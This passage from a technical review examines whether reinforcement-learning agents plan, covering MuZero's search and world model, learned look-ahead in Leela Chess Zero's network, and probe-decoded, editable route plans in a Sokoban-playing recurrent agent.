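Training on the results of search helps MuZero learn. When Schrittwieser and colleagues removed the search and trained the same network on Ms. Pacman with Q-learning, a model-free method that estimates the value of each action from experience, the agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. They also built a version that uses the latest network to search old positions again. With 200 million frames of play per game, this version reached a median Atari score of 731%, where 100% is the level of a human tester. The best model-free agent given the same amount of play scored 431%.

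### How much skill comes from search at decision time

The value of searching before a move depends heavily on the game. In Go, a fully trained MuZero kept getting stronger as its search time increased to ten seconds per move, a hundred times what it had used in training. In Atari, the gains were small and stopped at about 100 simulations, and the network played well without search.

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, separated three uses of search: computing the training targets, choosing moves during training, and choosing moves at test time. They trained variants of MuZero on eight tasks. In three of them, the agent controls a simulated body. It has to swing up a double pendulum in Acrobot, run in Cheetah and stand up in Humanoid. Hero and Ms. Pacman are Atari games, and Minipacman is a small copy of Ms. Pacman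 with changing mazes. The other two are Sokoban and Go on a 9×9 board. In the table, 0 is the score of an untrained network and 100 is that of the full MuZero. None of the variants shown searches at test time. The tasks are in ascending order of their scores in the last column.

| Task | Search for targets only | Search for training moves only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
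| 9×9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

Another variant, which looked only one step ahead to compute its targets and never searched to choose a move, had a median of 46.7. Search during training accounts for most of the improvement, and search at test time adds about ten points. The effect of removing search at test time varied widely between tasks, however. The agent's win rate in Go against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level, fell from 72% to 40%, and its score in Acrobot fell by two thirds. In Sokoban, which looks like a pure planning problem, it still solved 85% of the levels, compared with 97% for the full program.

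These figures do not show whether the network, when run without search, relies on heuristics or plans internally. Researchers have studied this question directly in Leela Chess Zero's network.

Deep search during training also made little difference in most tasks. Hamrick and colleagues limited the tree during training to one, two, three or five moves, kept the number of simulations constant, and then tested the network alone. A depth of two gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees improved performance in Go, Sokoban, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman, but reduced it in Minipacman.

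More search at test time could lower scores. On the seven tasks other than Go, raising the budget from its normal level to 625 simulations lowered the median by 4.7 points. Replacing the learned model with the real simulator raised the median by only about two points over the normal agent, so model errors cannot be the whole explanation. A breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the prior, did far worse than no search, even with the real simulator. The value estimates were apparently unreliable for actions the agent rarely takes, and breadth-first search does not avoid those actions.

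The same study tested the common belief that planning helps an agent cope with new situations. Agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes then played in mazes of a different kind. Searching with the learned model improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which they dropped sharply. Searching with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but scores stayed well below those of agents trained directly on the new mazes. An agent that plans at every step can therefore still generalise poorly if the network that proposes and evaluates its plans does not generalise.

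### What the learned model gets right

The world model is part of the difficulty. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 80 agents on Atari Breakout and two control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. They fed sequences of actions into each agent's model and compared the predicted total reward with the reward that the same actions earned in the real environment. The predictions were nearly perfect over one or two steps, but the errors grew with every further step, even when the actions followed the agent's own policy.

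The model's prediction errors grew even more for behaviour unlike the agent's own. He and colleagues tested the model on every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two tasks. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted that sequence's reward. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits what search can discover, because the search will move away from a good strategy if the model predicts too little reward for it.

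One test of how well the model alone supports planning replaced the prior with equal probabilities for all actions, and the value network with simulated play to a fixed depth. Search then worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior restored, search improved on the network's own choices in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. The prior therefore not only saves time but also keeps the search close to the agent's usual behaviour, where the model is accurate. MuZero's planning depends more on that behaviour than the program's design suggests, and it would probably struggle when a good plan requires something the agent has hardly ever done.

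In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) asked why MuZero plays so well despite these errors. They trained a decoder to turn its hidden states back into pictures of the game. In 9×9 Go and in Gomoku, a game won by placing five stones in a row, the pictures stayed fairly accurate for many imagined moves. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball in Breakout soon blurred or vanished. One Gomoku search continued past Black's win until White also had five in a row, but the predicted value still showed a win for Black.

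Their explanation is that the search averages many values. In Go, some predictions were too high and others too low, so the average was more accurate than a typical single prediction. Averaging only helps if the errors cancel. More simulations made the program stronger in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong, which it had already mastered. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, the program's scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations.

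### Dreamer: a world model without search

An agent can also use a world model only during training. He and colleagues point out that this is how Dreamer, a family of agents that learn from imagined sequences of events, uses its model. The policy network trains on those sequences and then chooses actions directly.

Suppose the gap in the first section's grid moves to the bottom row, and both agents' world models already include the change. An agent that searches with its model can find the new route on its next move. Dreamer's policy would first need more imagined practice, unless the network had learned to plan internally or had seen enough layouts to have a rule for this one. Hamrick and colleagues note that methods like Dreamer's, like model-free agents, tend to be brittle in unfamiliar situations.

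### Tree search and policy gradients

There is a mathematical link between MuZero's search and training by policy gradient. In regularised policy optimisation, an algorithm looks for action probabilities that give a high expected value but pays a penalty for moving far from the current policy. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, proved that the visit counts in AlphaZero's search approximately solve such a problem:

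$$\bar\pi=\arg\max_{y}\Bigl[\sum_a q_a y_a-\lambda_N\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{y_a}\Bigr],\qquad \lambda_N=c\,\frac{\sqrt N}{|A|+N}$$

Here $y$ is any set of probabilities for the actions, $q_a$ is the search's value for action $a$, $\pi_\theta$ is the network's prior, $N$ is the number of simulations, $|A|$ is the number of actions, and $c$ is a constant. The second sum is zero when $y$ equals the prior and grows as $y$ differs more from it. The proof shows that each new visit goes to the action for which a small increase in visit count would raise this objective most.

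In the puzzle, with $N = 5$ and $c = 1.25$, the weight $\lambda_N$ is 0.40 and the exact solution gives right a probability of 67%, compared with 60% from the visit counts. Without the penalty, the probability of right would be 100%, because it has the higher value. At 800 simulations $\lambda_N$ falls to 0.04, so a long search depends mostly on the values it has found, while a short search stays close to the network's first guess.

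Grill and colleagues replaced the visit counts with the exact solution and got much better results on Ms. Pacman with five simulations per move, where counts can only give probabilities in multiples of one fifth. With about 24 or more simulations, the two versions performed similarly.

A regularised policy gradient method takes one small step towards solving a problem of this form, whereas the search nearly solves it for a single position. The two methods therefore turn action values into a policy in similar ways. If they had the same action values, they would update the network in much the same direction.

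However, the theorem takes the values $q_a$ as given, and the two methods estimate them differently. REINFORCE uses the returns of episodes the agent has played, while MuZero uses the predicted results of moves it has simulated but not played. The theorem gives no reason to think that a network trained by policy gradient simulates anything, or that both methods arrive at the same policy in practice. Branwen expects convergence, but the theorem supports it only for the update rule, not for what the trained agents compute.

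### Whether built-in search still pays

Recent surveys still present search at decision time as an advantage. According to *World Models* (2026), it lets an agent adapt to unfamiliar states and recover from mistakes in its model or policy. The experiments with MuZero only partly support this, since its model is least reliable for unfamiliar behaviour and search barely helped it in new mazes. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) more carefully claims that planning allows fast adaptation when the model is accurate. That fits the results better, although Hamrick and colleagues found that planning with a perfect simulator still requires good value estimates.

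Current research also looks for ways to reduce search and computation in agents that plan with world models, as in *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026). *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead considers an agent that reads a world model's source code and writes a program to choose the actions. The agent can then reason about consequences while writing the program, and the finished program may be just a set of rules.

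## Leela Chess Zero: a network trained to copy search

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero. Its network learned to choose moves by copying the results of a tree search. Researchers can switch off the search and let the network choose moves alone, to test whether such training teaches a network to look ahead or only to reproduce the conclusions a search would reach.

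### What the network copies

As in AlphaZero, training moves the network's probability for each move towards that move's share of the search's visits. A second output, the value head, learns to predict the result of the game. Most of the research concerns a version called T82. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that T82 learned from searches guided by an earlier network rather than by T82 itself.

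The visit shares describe only the next move. Suppose the search gives 90% of its visits to a knight sacrifice because it has found a forced checkmate. The network is given the position and the 90%, but not the later moves that lead to mate. If it represents those moves anyway, it must have learned to work them out because they help predict the search's choice.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much strength T82 loses without search. In the paper's tournament, T82's Elo rating, the usual measure of chess strength, was 2292 when it played its most probable move and 2858 when it used a search of 400 simulations. At that difference, the weaker player scores about 4% of the points. On a set of 10,000 puzzles, T82 solved 88.6% without search and 99.6% with it. The network has therefore learned to reproduce much of what the search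 finds, but far from all of it.

### Evidence for a represented future move

T82 is a transformer, a type of network that keeps a separate list of activations for each part of its input, here each of the 64 squares. It updates these lists in 15 layers, each with 24 attention heads that move information between squares. A head has 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares, that determine how much one square receives from another. The network's score for a move depends only on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also represent future moves at the squares those moves involve.

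They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess. Each puzzle has one winning first move and comes with the best continuation for both sides, at least three moves long if White's and Black's moves count separately. They kept a puzzle only if it met three requirements:

1. A very small chess network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10%, so the moves were hard to find.
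2. T82 gave each of those moves at least 50%.
3. The small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the line was close to forced.

About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If T82 looks ahead, information stored at h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a slightly altered copy of each position, for example by removing a pawn. They chose alterations that made T82 reject the winning move but barely changed the small network's output, so that the alterations were less likely to be obvious. They then ran T82 on the original position and replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered copy, a technique called activation patching. They measured the effect in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where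 $p$ is the probability T82 gave the winning move.

At layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, averaged 0.55, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%. Patching had the most effect at the altered square in early layers, at the third move's landing square in middle layers, and at the first move's landing square near the end.

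One attention head, L12H12, helps explain the last change because it often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's, which in the example would be from h4 to g6. Setting the single weight that links these two squares to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 is equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

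Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. Jenner and colleagues found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles with more than three moves, they stopped the heads for the type of piece that made the third move from carrying information away from its landing square. The log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. This suggests that the network uses these heads to predict what a piece would attack after it moved, which is a consequence of the move.

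Finally, they trained a probe to read the third move from the activations. It starts from the first move's landing square $t_1$ and gives every square $y$ a probability of being the third move's landing square $t_3$:

$$\Pr(t_3=y \mid t_1)=\operatorname{softmax}_y\bigl(h_y^{\top}U^{\top}V h_{t_1}+c\bigr)$$

Here $h_y$ is the list of activations at $y$, $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices, $c$ is a learned constant, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A similar formula predicts the square the piece comes from. The probe reached 92% accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15% on a copy of T82 with random weights. The third move is therefore much easier to read from the trained network's activations than from the position alone.

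### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments to longer lines. Probes could still decode the fifth move, though less accurately. Their accuracy on the seventh move was low, but higher than on a random network. The attention head L12H12 also carried information back from fifth and seventh moves when the preceding captures followed a similar pattern. This suggests that the network reuses a mechanism at different depths rather than memorising a separate rule for each.

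But the mechanism depends heavily on the type of position. L12H12 matters most when the opponent's reply captures on the square where the first piece landed, especially if the line ends in checkmate. Such captures occur in 83% of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues kept, but in only 47% of the original collection. In puzzles without such a capture, the other effects they measured were weaker, and zeroing the single weight in L12H12 no longer mattered more than zeroing all the others. Cruz found that a different head, L12H17, is more active when no checkmate is near.

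Probes can read the opponent's reply, but when it lands on a different square from the other moves in the line, patching that square has little direct effect. This is surprising because the rest of the line depends on the reply, so it should matter a great deal to a planner. Jenner and colleagues suggest that most replies in their puzzles are obvious, or that removing the best reply does not make the first move look any worse.

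Cruz also selected 609 puzzles in which T82 splits its probability about evenly between two first moves, each with its own continuation. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. An agent that compares continuations would respond this way. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single line, and they do not show how the network turns a continuation into a preference.

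A newer Leela network, BT4, also appears to consider candidate moves separately and in parallel. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke its computation into thousands of simple features and found the 100 that most affected each of its two preferred moves. On average, the two sets shared 7% of their combined features. However, having separate features for two moves does not require BT4 to represent what might follow either one.

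Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network could learn the pattern "sacrifice the knight on g6 if a rook can reach h4" from many similar games. Information at h4 would then affect the knight move, and a probe might read the rook move, without the network ever simulating the exchange. Because L12H12 is reused for later moves, the network is less likely to rely on a large collection of such patterns. But L12H12 is also sensitive to captures and checkmates, which suggests that these patterns are part of the mechanism.

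### Solutions that the output overrides

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, asked what happens when T82 gets a puzzle wrong. They found the move T82 would choose after each layer by skipping the contributions of all later layers. Its play improves as more layers are included, from an Elo rating of 609 after the first layer to about 1000 in the middle and 2268 at the end.

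In one puzzle that T82 solves, Black must sacrifice a knight on g3 and then give checkmate with a rook on h6. The sacrifice is the top choice at layer 6, but a losing queen check replaces it at layers 9 and 10. At layer 12 the top choice is the rook move to h6, which gives mate only after the sacrifice. The final output assigns the sacrifice a probability of 87.5%.

In other puzzles, the correct move ranks first in a middle layer but not in the output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that T82 solves. They also required T82 to find the solver's later moves once the first had been played.

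| | Solved puzzles | Forgotten puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Number of puzzles | 23,601 | 8,648 |
| Best accuracy of the probe for the third move | 90% | 79% |
| Probability of the solution one layer before the end (median) | 46.9% | 26.2% |
| Probability of the solution in the output (median) | 79.5% | 15.9% |
| Share of visits the training search gives the solution (mean) | 95.3% | 93.1% |
| Value head's probability of a win before the solution move (mean) | 63.0% | 21.6% |
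| Value head's probability of a win after the solution move (mean) | 88.6% | 75.6% |

The look-ahead mechanism works much as usual in forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's square and zeroing the single weight in L12H12 both have unusually large effects. But the middle layers play weakly and their preferred move often changes, so some correct moves could be ranked first by chance. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the solution was still ranked first one layer before the end. Zeroing the weight in L12H12 removed the solution from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they zeroed all the head's other weights. Also zeroing the corresponding weight in a second head raised the figure to 44.4%. Look-ahead therefore supports the solution in a large minority of these puzzles, and perhaps in more,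 since information can also travel by other routes.

The overriding seems to come from a learned preference for safe play. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, while T82 chooses a quiet move in 68.3%. In ordinary games, giving up material is usually a bad move, so caution is a useful heuristic. Sandmann and colleagues measured caution with the formulas that an old version of Stockfish, another chess engine, used to score features such as king safety and threats. They found that the last layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

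They then added a vector to the activations one layer before the end to make T82 less sensitive to the opponent's threats. They had chosen the vector and its strength using a separate set of ordinary puzzles. With this change, T82 solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, and random vectors helped far less. On the ordinary puzzles, it gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures, but the vector does more than uncover solutions T82 had already found. With it, T82 also solved 34.4% of the ordinary puzzles that no layer had solved before. A more aggressive player will do better on puzzles in general, because so many require sacrifices. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether their safety measures simply identified captures, checks and sacrifices, and found that this explained only part of the effect.

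Lin and colleagues found a similar failure in BT4, in a position where White can checkmate immediately. BT4 gave the mating move only 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. When they removed a White pawn that plays no part in the checkmate, the mating move rose to 91.7%. They attribute the original choice to an exaggerated concern with defence.

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, T82's value head rates the position after the solution above the position after the move T82 chose. Before the move, however, it puts the chance of winning at only 21.6% on average. The network can identify a good position once it is on the board, but its estimate one move earlier does not reflect that the position is available. An agent that tried both moves and compared the value head's ratings would nearly always choose correctly. This fits the results of Ruoss and colleagues, in which T82 solved 95.9% of their puzzles when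 it tried every legal move and chose by the value head's ratings, compared with 88.6% when it chose by move probabilities.

The search that produces the training target gives the solution 93.1% of its visits, so the target does not explain the network's failure. With search switched on, Leela finds the solution to 53.7% of forgotten puzzles after evaluating eight positions, 92.0% after 128 and 99.1% after 2,048. In these puzzles, the network has learned some of the look-ahead but does not reach the search's conclusion, which it was trained to copy.

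Removing the last layer would recover about 3,800 of the forgotten puzzles but lose about 5,500 that T82 now solves. The last layer is mostly useful, even though it sometimes overrides a better calculation.

### How far this meets the definition of planning

In the positions these experiments cover, T82 meets the first condition for planning, that it forms plans. It represents the third move of a continuation and, more weakly, later moves and sometimes an alternative line. In solved puzzles it also meets the third condition, that plans influence the choice, because interfering with its representation of the future move changes the present one. In forgotten puzzles, the future move still affects the probability of the solution but does not decide the outcome.

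The second condition requires the network to evaluate a plan by predicting its consequences, and the evidence for this is incomplete. The experiment with the piece heads suggests that the network computes what a piece could do after a future move. When Lin and colleagues made BT4 treat the pawn on the mating square as if a rook defended it, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.8% to 9.3%. Both results show that the networks take account of consequences. But nobody has found the step at which T82 evaluates the end of one line, compares it with another and chooses the better one. The experiments therefore establish look-ahead but show only that planning is plausible.

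The choice of puzzles also limits the conclusion. Jenner and colleagues kept only difficult puzzles that T82 solves, because when the network fails, it may be looking ahead along a different line, and researchers would not know which future move to search for. The 92% accuracy therefore does not measure how often T82 looks ahead in a normal game, where many positions need no calculation. It also does not measure how often look-ahead leads to the right move, because T82 solved every puzzle in the set. Forgotten puzzles make up 27% of the two sets that Sandmann and colleagues collected, and a study of solved puzzles alone would miss them all.

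However, the selection does not create the effect, because the filters used only the networks' move probabilities and did not require any particular square or attention head to matter. T82 can therefore look ahead, but its successes cannot show how reliably it does so.

### Networks trained on an engine's evaluations

Ruoss and colleagues trained chess transformers in a related way, using estimates from Stockfish. They took positions from ten million human games and had Stockfish search for 50 milliseconds on every legal move, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after a move. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

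The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of the puzzles, compared with 99.8% for its teacher. Few of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, so it could not have memorised most of the answers.

Experiments with smaller networks give a hint about whether the network looks ahead. With the number of parameters held constant, 2-layer networks solved 54.7% of puzzles, 16-layer networks solved 81.3%, and 32-layer networks did slightly worse than the 16-layer ones. A search needs successive steps, which a network could spread over its layers, but complicated heuristics can also need many layers. Jenner and colleagues think this kind of network may have learned to look ahead, since the largest one resembles T82 in design and strength, but they tested only T82 themselves.

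Copying estimates also leaves out part of what a search provides. The training data recorded every forced mate Stockfish found as a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or ten, so the network sometimes switched between ways to win without making progress. Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish choose the move in such positions.

The method is no longer unusual. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) uses a similar network trained with a newer version of Stockfish. According to *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), Leela's developers aim to make the network play as well as possible, not to reproduce another engine's search. In both approaches the network learns from the results of a search, so neither can show whether look-ahead also develops without one, as it appears to have done in the Sokoban agent.

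## A Sokoban agent trained by policy gradient

Leela's network learned by copying a search, so its look-ahead may come from that search. Guez and colleagues trained an agent to play the puzzle game Sokoban by policy gradient, from reward alone, with no search or world model in the surrounding program. Researchers have since decoded the agent's intended routes from its activations, changed those routes, and traced the weights that build them. This is the best-studied case of planning in a model-free agent, although the network suits Sokoban unusually well.

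### The puzzle

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. Walking into a box moves it one square ahead if that square is free. The player cannot pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner can never be moved out, and if the corner is not a target, the level is lost. The levels in these experiments have an 8×8 playing area with four boxes and four targets.

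The agent gets +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for finishing the level and a small penalty for every step. These rewards can mislead a short-sighted agent. Suppose a corridor has a target at its entrance, with a box next to it, and a second box and target at its far end. Pushing the first box onto the first target earns +1 immediately but seals the corridor, so the agent can never finish. It should push the box out of the way instead. With the discount factor of 0.97 that Bush and colleagues used, if the level then takes thirty moves, the final bonus is worth $10 \times 0.97^{30}$, or about 4, at the start, which is still more than the immediate +1. In most other levels, the nearest target is a good choice. Training therefore favours any mechanism that can tell the two situations apart.

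Memorising solutions would not work, because the agent trained on 900,000 levels and then had to solve new ones. General rules are also hard to find because Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, meaning no known method solves every level quickly as the levels grow.

### A memory shaped like the board

Guez and colleagues called their network a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its memory has the same layout as the board. The standard version has three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square. The network updates a square's numbers using the numbers for that square and its eight neighbours, with the same weights across the board. It makes three passes through all the layers, called ticks, before each move and keeps its memory from one move to the next. It also sends a summary of the whole board to every square, so some information can travel faster than one square per update.

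Training uses a version of REINFORCE in which the network itself learns to estimate the baseline. After a billion steps, the agent solved 99% of new levels of the standard difficulty. Two other systems had structure meant specifically for planning. One, an agent that simulated futures with a world model, solved 84%, and the other, a network designed to imitate value iteration, solved 56%.

### Evidence from behaviour

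Guez and colleagues judged planning by its effects, and the agent did well on their tests. It had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by just 3.5% on levels with seven. The reported drop for the earlier agent that used a world model was 34%. When they limited training to 10,000 levels, the agent's success rate was 6.5% lower on new levels than on the ones it had trained on. The gap was 33.5% for a smaller version with one layer and one tick. The agent's results on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5% when they made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start so that the network could run extra ticks.

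These results left open whether the agent plans, because a large set of rules about corners, corridors and nearby boxes might also work for levels with seven boxes, and a network can benefit from extra ticks without planning.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a copy of the agent and noticed that it often walked in circles before doing anything irreversible. They decoded its plan with probes and found that the plan changed 60% faster during these cycles than at other times. They also trained an agent that was penalized less for standing still than for walking. It spent about as many steps in cycles as before but stood still for more of them, as expected if the cycles serve to gain time. In levels where the first box can block the rest, the agent normally pushed that box onto a target about four steps too early,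 but forcing it to stand still for six steps prevented the mistake.

### Decoding routes from single squares

Bush and colleagues looked for the plan itself. They guessed that the network might store it as facts about individual squares, and trained linear probes to decode two of them:

- from which direction the agent will next enter the square, if it ever will;
- in which direction the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever will.

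The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. Each probe's only input is the 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square. Most squares have the answer "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would have high accuracy. Bush and colleagues instead used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most of the true cases of a class and raises few false alarms.

In the middle layer, the scores for the four push directions were between 0.91 and 0.93. A comparison probe given only the contents of the square on the board scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. Adding the eight surrounding squares raised its score to about 0.4. The agent's own movements were somewhat harder to decode, with scores of 0.82 to 0.83. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a similar probe on their copy of the agent could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

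Together, the answers for all squares form a map of arrows, which usually join into routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a plan as an ordered list of its next actions. Probes for the entries in such a list did only a little better than probes on the raw board, even though they took a whole layer as input. The plan therefore seems to be a map rather than a list, and where routes cross, the map alone often doesn't determine the order of moves.

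### How the plans develop

To watch a plan form, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 ticks during which the board did not change. They decoded the map after every tick and compared it with what the agent later did. The match improved over the 15 ticks in all three layers. The map need not have improved if the extra ticks had only helped the agent react better once it started moving.

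The researchers then built versions of the corridor puzzle with corridors from 2 to 14 squares long. In the shortest ones, the agent solved at least half of the levels with no extra time. As the corridors grew longer, it needed one, two and finally three idle steps to reach the same success rate. In the longest, the decoded plan at first had the agent push the nearby box straight onto the target. The planned path then grew backwards from the far end of the corridor. When it reached the entrance, the plan changed to pushing the nearby box aside. A fixed rule for recognising corridors would not obviously need more time in proportion to their length.

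In other levels, routes also grew forwards from boxes until they met routes growing backwards from targets, and several routes could grow during a single tick. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, which explores from both ends at once. Most built-in planners, including MuZero, search only forwards. Sokoban suits bidirectional search because the boxes and targets are both visible from the start.

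Some plans changed in ways that suggest the network was evaluating them. In one level, the first plan sent a box down a short corridor, which would have cut the agent off from another box and target. A few ticks later, the plan took a longer route around the corridor. In another level, the plan sent two boxes to the same target, and the network then redirected the only one that could go elsewhere. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route during an episode, the network found another route. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it sometimes kept the old route.

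These are handpicked examples from specially designed levels. They show what the network can do, but not how often it corrects a bad plan.

### Making the agent take the longer route

To test whether the map controls behaviour, Bush and colleagues added their probes' vectors to the network's memory. They built 400 levels that each offered a short and a long route, 200 for walking to the boxes and 200 for pushing one box to a target. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one, and used random vectors as a control. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

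| Layer changed | Agent takes longer path: probe vectors | Random vectors | Box takes longer route: probe vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The controls matter because random vectors redirected the agent in about 30% of cases. This may be because almost any disturbance on the short path can push the agent off it. Results also varied widely from one random vector to another. The contrast was clearest for boxes in the third layer, where the probe vectors succeeded about twenty times as often as random ones. After the intervention, the decoded maps showed a connected long route that extended beyond the squares the researchers had altered, which suggests that the network had formed a new plan around the change.

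Another experiment used 200 corridor levels that the agent never solved without idle steps, which gave it extra time to compute. Adding an arrow to its plan at the corridor entrance, as if the backward path had already reached it, let the agent solve such levels without the idle steps. Editing the plan directly could therefore replace some of the computation that normally produces it.

Taufeeque and colleagues tried a more demanding version on difficult levels not designed for the test. At a random moment, they changed the arrow on a box's square. The box went in the new direction in 49.3% of cases, and at least one of the three alternative directions worked in 82.5%. Many of the failures were pushes that would have jammed the box against a wall, so the network may discard a planned push if it leads to an obvious dead end. Changing the arrows for the agent's own path worked in only 7.1% of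 cases, or 20.7% when they counted the best of the alternatives. The high success rates for walking paths therefore do not carry over to ordinary hard levels.

Changes during training provide further evidence. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they measured how well probes could decode the map and how many more of 1,000 medium levels the agent solved when given five idle steps. The two measures rose together. This correlation would be weak evidence alone, because many abilities improve early in training. But the copies that gained most from the idle steps also tended to be those whose maps improved most during them, which ties the benefit more closely to the plan.

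### The weights that build a plan

Probes show that a plan exists but not how the network makes it. Taufeeque and colleagues later found that they didn't need probes. The network has three layers of 32 channels each, and a channel holds one number for each square of the board. Many channels have a simple meaning. For example, one might be high wherever the agent will push a box to the right. Of the 96 channels, 59 hold planned movements of boxes, the agent or both, and the researchers call these path channels.

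To check their labels, they repeatedly erased the information a group of channels carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute the channels from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the number of medium levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels does not fully explain this difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%.

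Some path channels hold moves for roughly the next ten steps, and others hold later ones. This lets the network plan two pushes on the same square. If one box must move right across a square and another must later move down across it, a long-term channel holds the second push until the first has happened.

The network builds routes with kernels, the small grids of weights through which neighbouring squares affect each other. If one leaves out turns and several details of the network, an update to the channel for pushes in direction $d$ looks roughly like this:

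$$x_d(s) \leftarrow f\Bigl(x_d(s) + a\,x_d(s-d) + b\,x_d(s+d) - c\sum_{d' \neq d} x_{d'}(s) + e_d(s)\Bigr)$$

Here $x_d(s)$ is the channel's value on square $s$, and $s-d$ and $s+d$ are the squares just before and after it in direction $d$. The weights $a$ and $b$ extend a route forwards and backwards by one square. The weight $c$ makes different directions on the same square suppress each other. The board input $e_d(s)$ is positive near boxes and targets and negative at walls, and $f$ keeps the values within limits.

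A simplified level shows how these parts work together. The box is at B, the target is at T, and the edges of the drawing are also walls.

```
.  .  .  .  .  .
.  B  .  .  #  .
.  .  #  #  #  .
.  .  .  .  T  .
```

Pushing the box right twice would jam it at the end of the upper corridor. The solution is to push it down twice and then right three times.

1. The input from the board starts routes at both ends. On the box's square, the channels for right and down both become active. On the square to the left of the target, the channel for right becomes active, because a push from there would put a box on the target.
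2. The kernels extend these routes. From the box, one route grows right into the corridor and another grows down. From the target, a route grows backwards along the bottom row.
3. The route in the corridor reaches the wall, where the channel for right is negative. The backward kernel carries this negative value from square to square towards the box and erases the route as it goes. Meanwhile, the route going down reaches the bottom row. Another kernel, which connects channels for different directions, joins it to the route from the target.
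4. On the box's square, down is now stronger than right and suppresses it. Other channels work out where the agent must stand to make that push, and from this the network gets its next move.

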